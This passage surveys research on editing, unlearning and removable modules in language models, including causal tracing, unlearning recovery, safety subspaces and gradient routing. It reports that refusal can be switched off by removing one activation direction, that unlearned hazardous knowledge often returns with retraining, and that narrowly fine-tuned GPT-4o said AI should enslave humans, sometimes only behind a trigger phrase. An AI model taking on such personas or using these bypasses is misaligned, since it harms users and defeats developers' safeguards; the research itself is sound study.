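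The tasks also differ. Qian and colleagues' four functions each have their own inputs and outputs and never need to exchange information, so once the connections separate, the functions must too. The digit task needs some exchange, and a connection that carries the necessary bit can also carry more information. A language model has no comparable set of independent inputs, and almost any ability may need information from any word in the text.

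The number of experts also matters in a mixture of experts. A layer with 32 experts has to process thousands of narrow topics, so most experts must handle many topics however the router assigns them. Thousands of tiny experts can divide the work more finely. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret when there are very many experts, but such models use more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computing power.

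The noise penalty may be hard to scale because the network needs enough data to learn which inputs are irrelevant to which outputs. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of independent functions. If one input needs about ten examples to cover its range, four inputs need around 10,000 and ten need around ten billion. Stronger noise separates the functions more clearly but makes the network less accurate.

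## Selective changes in behaviour on shared parameters

Most language models have no known boundaries between groups of parameters. Developers still want to correct one fact, delete one body of knowledge or preserve one behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, without affecting anything else. This can work even when the altered weights also serve other functions.

Suppose one layer stores two facts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Its input activations are (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 2) for the Colosseum, and it multiplies them by a 2 × 2 weight matrix, so both facts depend on all four weights. Let d be the change we want in the output for the Eiffel Tower, and let u = (2, −1). Adding the matrix du<sup>T</sup> to the weights changes that output by d, because the dot product of u and (1, 1) is 1. The output for the Colosseum stays the same, because the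 dot product of u and (1, 2) is 0. The edit is selective for these two inputs, although the parameters are not modular. But it would also change the output for a third landmark with activations (2, 1) by 3d.

### Editing a fact

ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes this kind of edit in a language model. It adds a rank-one matrix to the second weight matrix of one feedforward block, so that the activations for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" produce a new answer. It uses statistics about the activations for other subjects to limit the edit's effect on those subjects.

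Meng and colleagues chose the block with causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations for one word at a few adjacent layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

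If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, because half of the loss would be recovered. On average, the feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers had large effects at the last word of the subject, so ROME edits there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, had learned, and replaced each with a false one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

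Nearly all the edits worked, which could be one reason for the weak correlation. At layer 6 they achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But success varied more when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals. Tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance, even when the goal was to erase a fact.

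Their explanation is that layers keep adding information to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. If layer 17 adds 1 in favour of "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that adds 3 in favour of "Rome" will change the answer to "Rome", although layer 6 had no part in the original answer. Causal tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, not which weights could be changed to alter the answer. In this example, layer 17's contribution also remains after the edit, which would matter to someone who wanted to delete the fact.

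Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit is no safer than the reverse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They first used an existing method to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and to push those activations in the direction of truth. This worked much better than editing 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

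The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at random heads were then often as good as edits at the chosen heads, and both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. They also tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A trained edit can evidently steer the model from many places, much as a trained patch can use a dormant pathway.

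Newer results are mostly consistent with this, but tracing is a better guide to where to edit at a coarser scale. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both, tracing and editing experiments identified the same broad region, the early and middle feedforward blocks at the last word of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success. This is compatible with the result for GPT-J, because an average over many facts can identify a useful region without showing where to edit any one of them.

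The traced location of a single fact can depend on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings it used. Some papers still use tracing to select layers, as *Moir* (2026) does for six model configurations.

Park and Jo also found that editing the right location does not guarantee the right behaviour. Edits worked in both kinds of model when the answer was one word, such as "Rome", but failed much more often in the masked models when the answer was longer. Those models fill in an answer piece by piece, and the researchers had fitted the edit only to a completely blank answer. Fitting it to partly filled answers as well restored much of the performance, so the problem was the missing inputs rather than the location.

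### Forgetting that further training can undo

Unlearning is usually more ambitious than editing because it aims to remove a whole body of knowledge. Researchers evaluate it with two sets of questions. Accuracy should fall on the forget set, which covers the unwanted knowledge, and stay high on the retain set, which covers knowledge the model should keep. A model that passes both tests shows behavioural modularity on those questions.

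A model that fails every question in the forget set after unlearning may still contain the knowledge. Suppose its answer is g·k, where k is a stored fact and g is a gate shared by all facts of the same kind. Unlearning could cause these failures by setting g to zero while leaving each k intact. Training the model on a few of the facts would then raise g again and restore its answers about the others, even though they weren't included in this retraining.

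Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning do not depend on what the answer was. For example, a model that has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded should have the same weights, apart from randomness in training, as if it had originally learned 1949 instead of 1948. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so they divided the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups that give no clues about each other. They then retrained the model on one group and measured its accuracy on the other.

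For knowledge from the model's original training, such as the dates of historical events, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, at settings that reduced retain accuracy by no more than 5%. Retraining often recovered the knowledge even after unlearning that did nothing to protect other knowledge, so the need for that protection does not fully explain the methods' limits.

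When the researchers instead tested invented birthdays, which they had taught the model in a separate round of fine-tuning, recovery fell below 35% for two of the methods but stayed high for the third. Tests that use recently added facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for older knowledge.

A low recovery rate does not prove removal either. If each fact were hidden behind its own gate, retraining on some facts might not reopen the gates for others. To try retraining on a difficult case, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Retraining therefore revealed the remaining knowledge in this case, but they are unsure whether it would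 in more natural ones.

### Checking the weights

More recent studies examine whether unlearning changes the right parameters, but nobody knows which parameters those are in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the parameters in advance. They trained language models on the personal details of six groups of invented people, and training on each group updated only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning then had to remove the details of three groups and preserve those of the other three.

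Each method's location score was the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share showed more sign of the edit than a random weight from elsewhere. Chance gives 0.5. When the task was to make the smaller model forget email addresses, the best ordinary method did nearly as well on the forget test as a method given the location of the addresses in the weights. But its location score was only 0.515, against 0.915 for the informed method. Two methods that try to locate the knowledge before editing did no better.

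The informed method was also the most resistant to further training meant to restore the addresses, but the best ordinary method resisted equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The experiment is good evidence that a model can stop outputting information without changes to the weights that store it. As Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker evidence that better targeting would help with ordinary models, whose knowledge may not be stored in any small set of weights.

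Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask a question that doesn't require a known location: does unlearning affect the model's handling of the forgotten subject more than its handling of closely related subjects? They use three collections of text. One contains the knowledge to forget, another contains related knowledge to keep, and the third is general text. For each collection, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss L is to every parameter θ<sub>i</sub>:

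F<sub>i</sub> = average of (∂L/∂θ<sub>i</sub>)²

They compare these values before and after unlearning, using the relative change ‖F<sub>before</sub> − F<sub>after</sub>‖ / ‖F<sub>before</sub>‖. A localised update should cause a larger change on the forgotten subject than on related ones. The table gives results for four of the 12 methods they used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show how much accuracy fell relative to the original model.

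| Method | Change, forget | Change, related | Change, general | Accuracy lost, forget | Accuracy lost, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29% | 16% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 9% | 7% |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 55% | 59% |

NPO looks selective when judged by accuracy, because it harmed the forgotten subject more than related ones. Inside the model, however, it affected the related subjects twice as much as the forgotten one. Across all 12 methods, the gap between forgotten and related subjects in the parameter measure was essentially uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy. Gradient difference, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, damaged everything.

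Only RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on the forget set, counted as even partially localised. However, the difference between 7.1% and 6.0% is smaller than the uncertainty in the 6.0% figure, and RMU fell into other categories on two other models. Its forgetting was also easy to reverse. After a fixed amount of further training, the model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subject, so an update can be concentrated on the right subject and still only suppress the model's knowledge of it.

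Ataee and Triantafillou do not treat their measure as a test of removal, since suppressing or rerouting knowledge could also change the sensitivities. The measure also depends on behaviour, because it uses the gradient of the loss on a text, which changes whenever the model's predictions for that text change.

Other evidence suggests that suppression comes first and deeper forgetting later. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, took an original model with parameters θ<sub>0</sub> and its unlearned version θ<sub>u</sub>, and tested models on the straight line between them:

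θ(t) = (1 − t)θ<sub>0</sub> + tθ<sub>u</sub>

For much of the line, the model behaved almost like the original. It then stopped reproducing word for word the news articles and books it was meant to forget, but it could still answer questions about them until further along the line. An unlearning method that stops too early could therefore pass a test for copied text even though the model still knows the content.

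Training did not follow this line, so the order along it in parameter space is not necessarily the order in time. Part of the effect may also come from the tests. A model that gets each word right with probability 0.99 reproduces a 20-word passage 82% of the time. If that probability drops to 0.9, the rate falls to 12%, while accuracy on a one-word answer falls only from 99% to 90%.

Cheng and Amiri also followed straight lines in parameter space from unlearned models to models retrained without the forgotten data. Forgetting usually changed abruptly along these lines, which they interpret as evidence that unlearning and retraining produce different mechanisms. It changed smoothly for only one method, NPO. Abrupt changes are not conclusive evidence, because reordering a network's neurons can also cause them without altering what the network computes. In another comparison, models along a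 smooth path had similar forget and retain scores but very different privacy leakage scores.

### Does separation make unlearning easier?

These studies compare unlearning methods. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether the model's own organisation matters by keeping the data and methods fixed and varying the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For a share of the training steps that ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, they directed what the model learned from biology articles into a small reserved set of parameters. This technique is meant for building removable modules, but they left the reserved parameters in place and used it only to vary the degree of separation.

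The more steps used it, the further apart the final-layer activations for biology and other subjects became. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared how much other knowledge was damaged at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the least separated one. With the third, the damage was smaller by a factor of 1.3, and the uncertainties overlapped.

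This is the most direct evidence here that a model's internal organisation affects how selectively it can forget. It doesn't show which kind of modularity is responsible. Wybitul and colleagues measured separation in the activations, but their training also concentrated biology knowledge in particular parameters, and either change might explain the result. They acknowledge that they could not vary entanglement alone.

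### Looking for a safety subspace

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless. If safety occupied its own directions in the weights, a developer could protect it by blocking later changes along those directions and allowing all others. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

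They built the candidate subspaces by subtracting the weights of the base model from those of its aligned version:

Δ = W<sub>aligned</sub> − W<sub>base</sub>

For each weight matrix, they found a subspace of directions that accounts for most of this difference. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they repeated the procedure with models they had trained only on safe responses. They could then split any later update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and measure each part's share of the update's squared size.

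In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The subspace did not contain a larger share of the harmful updates than of the useful ones. The leading alignment directions affected behaviour more than the same number of random directions, but they increased mathematical ability and harmfulness alike. They conclude that these are simply directions in which changes to the weights have large effects.

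In the second experiment, which was closer to the intended use, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 7B on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness rose from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then removed the part of the update inside the supposed safety subspace, hoping to remove the added harmfulness and keep the improvement in mathematics, but both declined together. Removing the leading alignment directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

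They also compared the leading directions of different updates. Harmful updates overlapped most with the useful ones, although harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment's effects and so might be expected to use the same directions as alignment. When they started from the models trained only on safe responses, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

In the last test, the researchers ran three versions of each model on 5,000 mathematics prompts and on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and compared the subspaces in which the activations mostly lay. The subspaces for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the subspace for the mathematics prompts.

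This last test doesn't show that the activations are "not linearly distinct", because comparing whole subspaces can miss a single direction that separates them. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations (x, 1) and harmless prompts produce (x, −1), where x varies widely in both. The two sets span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

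In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they could control refusal in 13 open chat models using a single direction in each model's activations. They found it by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, with little effect on other abilities.

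The two results are compatible. Many weights can write to one refusal direction while also serving other purposes, so refusal can be separable in the activations but not in the parameters. Refusal is also only one part of safety. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models to give harmful answers, and a model that refuses less has not necessarily learned to do that. Their experiments show that the subspaces they built from weight differences do not cleanly filter out harm, but other directions or a nonlinear division might do better.

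### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with code that has security flaws, and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

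The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. This is probably a fairer estimate, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for being revealing.

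When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code produced no broad misalignment. The model apparently learned something from the intention that the examples implied. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the model later gave misaligned answers only when the phrase appeared.

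This resembles the toy network with one shared weight, where training the left output also changed the right one. It is harder to identify what the tasks share in GPT-4o. To propose an answer, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found features that correspond to kinds of character, including one for a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model already had a representation of a malicious character from its original training, and the easiest way to learn to write bad code was to activate it.

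The broad effect can be easy to reverse. The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Another 2025 paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and used it to suppress misalignment in others trained on different data. A single direction can thus control many kinds of bad behaviour, which makes them easy to suppress together but does not provide a way to suppress one without the others.

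## Training modules that can be removed

Unlearning methods have to find knowledge that training has spread through the parameters. A developer can avoid this search by reserving some parameters before training starts and controlling what the model stores in them. If the model stores everything it learns about virology in one reserved set, deleting that set should remove the knowledge and little else.

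### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter that affects the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label. A 0 in the mask stops the example from changing the corresponding part of the network. The mask affects only the update, so the prediction can still use all the parameters.

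Suppose a model's output on virology text is *c* + *a*, where *c* is a core parameter and *a* belongs to a removable module. The correct output is 1, both parameters start at 0, the loss is ½(*c* + *a* − 1)² and the step size is 0.5. Ordinary training raises both parameters to 0.5 in one step, so deleting *a* leaves half of the ability. If training on virology text updates only *a*, then *a* rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1 while *c* stays at 0, so deleting *a* removes the whole ability.

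Cloud and colleagues first used routing on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other half, and penalised large values. A new decoder trained on only the second half of the numbers could reconstruct only 5–9. Routing can therefore separate functions in the activations too. An encoder trained on only five of the digits can also represent the other five well, so this separation is not automatic.

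Researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a language model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two documents. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text. They caution that the results depend heavily on which data they route, where they route it and how strong the masks are.

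### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built several removable modules into one model using gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM would let a developer give a vetted laboratory access to the model's advanced virology knowledge and withhold it from everyone else, without training two models.

Each feedforward block has a large core and one small auxiliary module for every specialised subject. The block adds up their outputs:

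h<sub>out</sub> = E<sub>core</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

Here m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The attention layers and all other shared parameters count as part of the core. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router. The labels decide which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards. Two probabilities, p<sub>as</sub> and p<sub>cr</sub>, determine what happens on each batch of text:

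| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with probability 1 − p<sub>cr</sub> | core | core |
| General text, with probability p<sub>cr</sub> | core and one random module | core and that module |
| Virology text, with probability 1 − p<sub>as</sub> | core and virology module | virology module |
| Virology text, with probability p<sub>as</sub> | core and virology module | core and virology module |

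To remove virology after training, the developer sets that module's m to 0 or deletes its weights.

Lowering p<sub>as</sub> isolates virology more strictly, but stops the core from learning the general skills that virology papers could teach it. Raising p<sub>cr</sub> trains the core to work with modules on or off, but the core can come to depend on a module that is always on. Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the core as frozen whenever the model learns from specialised text, which corresponds to p<sub>as</sub> = 0. But in their main experiments, Roland and colleagues set p<sub>as</sub> to 0.3 or 0.5, so the core learned from up to half of the specialised batches.

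### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline: an ordinary model trained on all the data. If s(ℓ) is the number of training steps after which the baseline reached a loss of ℓ on a given subject, then

compute ratio = s(ℓ<sub>model</sub>) / s(ℓ<sub>baseline</sub>)

where ℓ<sub>baseline</sub> is the baseline's final loss. For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, its loss falls in proportion to s<sup>−0.1</sup>, and it finishes at 3.00. A model with a loss of 3.15 is at the level the baseline reached after about 6,140 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.61.

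So a loss only 5% higher lowers the ratio by 39%. A ratio of 0.61 also doesn't mean that the model has 61% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper, such as grammar, can be learned from general text, so even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above zero. The target score on a removed subject is the score of a model trained without that subject.

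### Comparison with filtered models

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model of 26 million parameters on two million short children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, they also trained five models on filtered data. One was trained on only the general topics, and each of the others on the general topics plus one of the four with modules.

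They also tested three alternatives. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the removed topics. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) each learn one topic on top of a frozen model trained only on general text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own expert of equal size, without a large shared core block. The last column of the table gives the score on removed topics after 75 steps of further training on a small sample of text about them.

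| Method | General | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of the filtered models in every column. In one test, the model continued a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, it wrote about a small glowing alien, and with the module off, it wrote about tiny robots in the fields. The adapters had lower scores on removed topics, but their base model had trained on only part of the general text and also did worse on general text.

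Roland and colleagues also varied GRAM's two settings on these stories. Raising p<sub>as</sub> from 0 to 1 improved the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p<sub>cr</sub> at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general text alone and 0.87 with a module switched on. With p<sub>cr</sub> at moderate values, both scores were about 0.93. With p<sub>cr</sub> at 1, the core's score alone fell to 0.79 because it had come to depend on the modules.

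The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The specialised subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. The general text included papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that the scores would reflect knowledge of a subject rather than familiarity with the layout of papers. GRAM and the adapters roughly matched the filtered models on general, retained and removed text, using a fifth of the training compute. Scaling a module's output from 0 up to 1 gradually restored performance on its subject, while the score on general text stayed the same.

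MaxEnt also seemed to remove the specialised subjects when judged only by the model's outputs. The researchers then trained each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, and measured its best score on other text from that subject. This training reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM, the adapters and the filtered models all resisted it about equally well.

Any model will improve somewhat in this test, because it learns something new from half a million tokens. The filtered models had never seen the specialised text, so their improvement measures this new learning. GRAM improved by about the same amount, so its deleted modules probably held most of what the model had learned from that text.

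The experiment also produced a double dissociation for every pair of modules. With only the virology module on, the model did well on virology and worse on nuclear physics, and with only the nuclear module on, it did the reverse. In Plaut and Shallice's reading network, a double dissociation did not show what each set of connections did. In this experiment, the training rule had assigned parameters to subjects in advance, and deleting modules tested that assignment.

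### Combining modules

If the four modules worked in any combination, one training run would give 16 versions of the model. With all four switched on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. Adding up all four low-rank adapters made the model worse at every subject. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. They report results for the core alone, each module alone and all four together, but not for the ten combinations of two or three.

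The difference in scores came from how the researchers trained the modules, not from their design. In models with 100 million parameters, GRAM gave similar results when it used low-rank adapters as its modules, and ordinary adapter training gave similar results when it used small feedforward modules.

### Missing labels

Filtering works only if the developer knows which texts to leave out. Roland and colleagues tested the methods with incomplete labels by removing half of the labels and training models of 400 million parameters. For filtering and the adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the core learned the specialised subjects from it. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated all the parameters. On the specialised subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60 after all the modules were removed, while filtering and the adapters both scored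 0.85. GRAM scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering, so a general loss of ability can't explain much of the difference on the specialised subjects.

The likely explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text first gives the module features that are useful for the whole subject. The module then helps predict similar unlabelled text, so the error is smaller and the core has less to learn.

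In the example with c and a, suppose a labelled text comes first and raises a to 0.5. The remaining error is 0.5, so an unlabelled text then raises c and a by 0.25 each. The output is now correct, so further texts change nothing, and deleting a reduces the output to 0.25. Filtering would discard the labelled text, and the unlabelled texts would raise c to 0.5, then 0.75, and eventually close to 1. Absorption requires the module to be active on unlabelled text. The DEMix expert for a removed subject is inactive on such text, and Cloud and colleagues found that DEMix failed to remove story topics unless every label was present.

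In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more directly. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with some parameters reserved for Spanish. In one case, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. Without its reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% as many.

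Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved parameters than in the others, as absorption predicts. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little knowledge of Spanish ended up in those parameters. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

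Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real classifier would probably miss unusual texts most often. Those may be the texts least like the labelled ones, and absorption depends on similarity. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

Shilov and colleagues tested more realistic labelling errors by training a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They used topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, which did not mark biology passages in articles on other subjects. At any given level of general performance, their method removed more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering did, although it needed about 5% more compute to reach that level. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. After unlearning with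 RMU, it took only 13 million.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with four specialised subjects at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of data with model size. They kept virology and removed the other three. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge, which a filtered model misses.

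The ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects. They also resisted further training better, but the test was less demanding for them because half a million tokens is about 22% of the text on one subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest.

GRAM's virology score rose above the trend at 5 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they added up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text had diluted those meant for the modules, and the researchers compensated by training on specialised text three or four times as often. The largest model used a new procedure that kept the gradients separate, but it was still trained on the extra text, so it learned more virology than intended.

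A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The new procedure raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects at about 0.7. But each condition in that comparison had only one run, as did each of the two largest model sizes. The paper reports no corrected run at 5 billion parameters. In the smaller models, GRAM closely matches filtering on retained virology partly because the researchers chose the amount of extra text to produce that match.

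### What the modules still share

The core works without the modules, but each module only adds to what the core computes and can't work alone. Damage to the core would therefore harm performance on every subject. The dependence also helps, because a module doesn't have to learn basic language from a small amount of text. Roland and colleagues blame DEMix's poor scores on its experts having to learn basic language that way.

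GRAM also does not constrain the representations inside each module, so modules with separate parameters can still use the same subspace. Suppose the virology module adds (2, 2) to a layer's output and the nuclear module adds (3, 3). Deleting the nuclear module's weights removes only the (3, 3), but ablating the direction (1, 1) in the activations removes both contributions.

Subjects that overlap may be impossible to separate. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, which a useful core should have. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found a harmless version of this problem. In their one-billion-parameter model, each of about six million Wikipedia articles used 500 shared neurons per layer plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Two selections overlap by about one neuron on average,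 so the modules share some parameters.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced its selection with that of the most similar other article. The model then failed on most facts that appeared only in the removed article, but still got right those that could be inferred from other text. A model retrained without the article also got these right, so filtering the training data has the same limit.

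Deleting a module also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has tested whether removing a module prevents a model from completing a dangerous task, and models of this size may be too weak for such a test to be informative. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

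It is also unknown whether the separation would survive instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. During this training, the core could learn to do what a module did, or come to depend on modules the developer wants to remove. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used routing after pretraining, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. But they added new modules to a frozen model, so their experiments do not test whether modules built during pretraining would stay separate.
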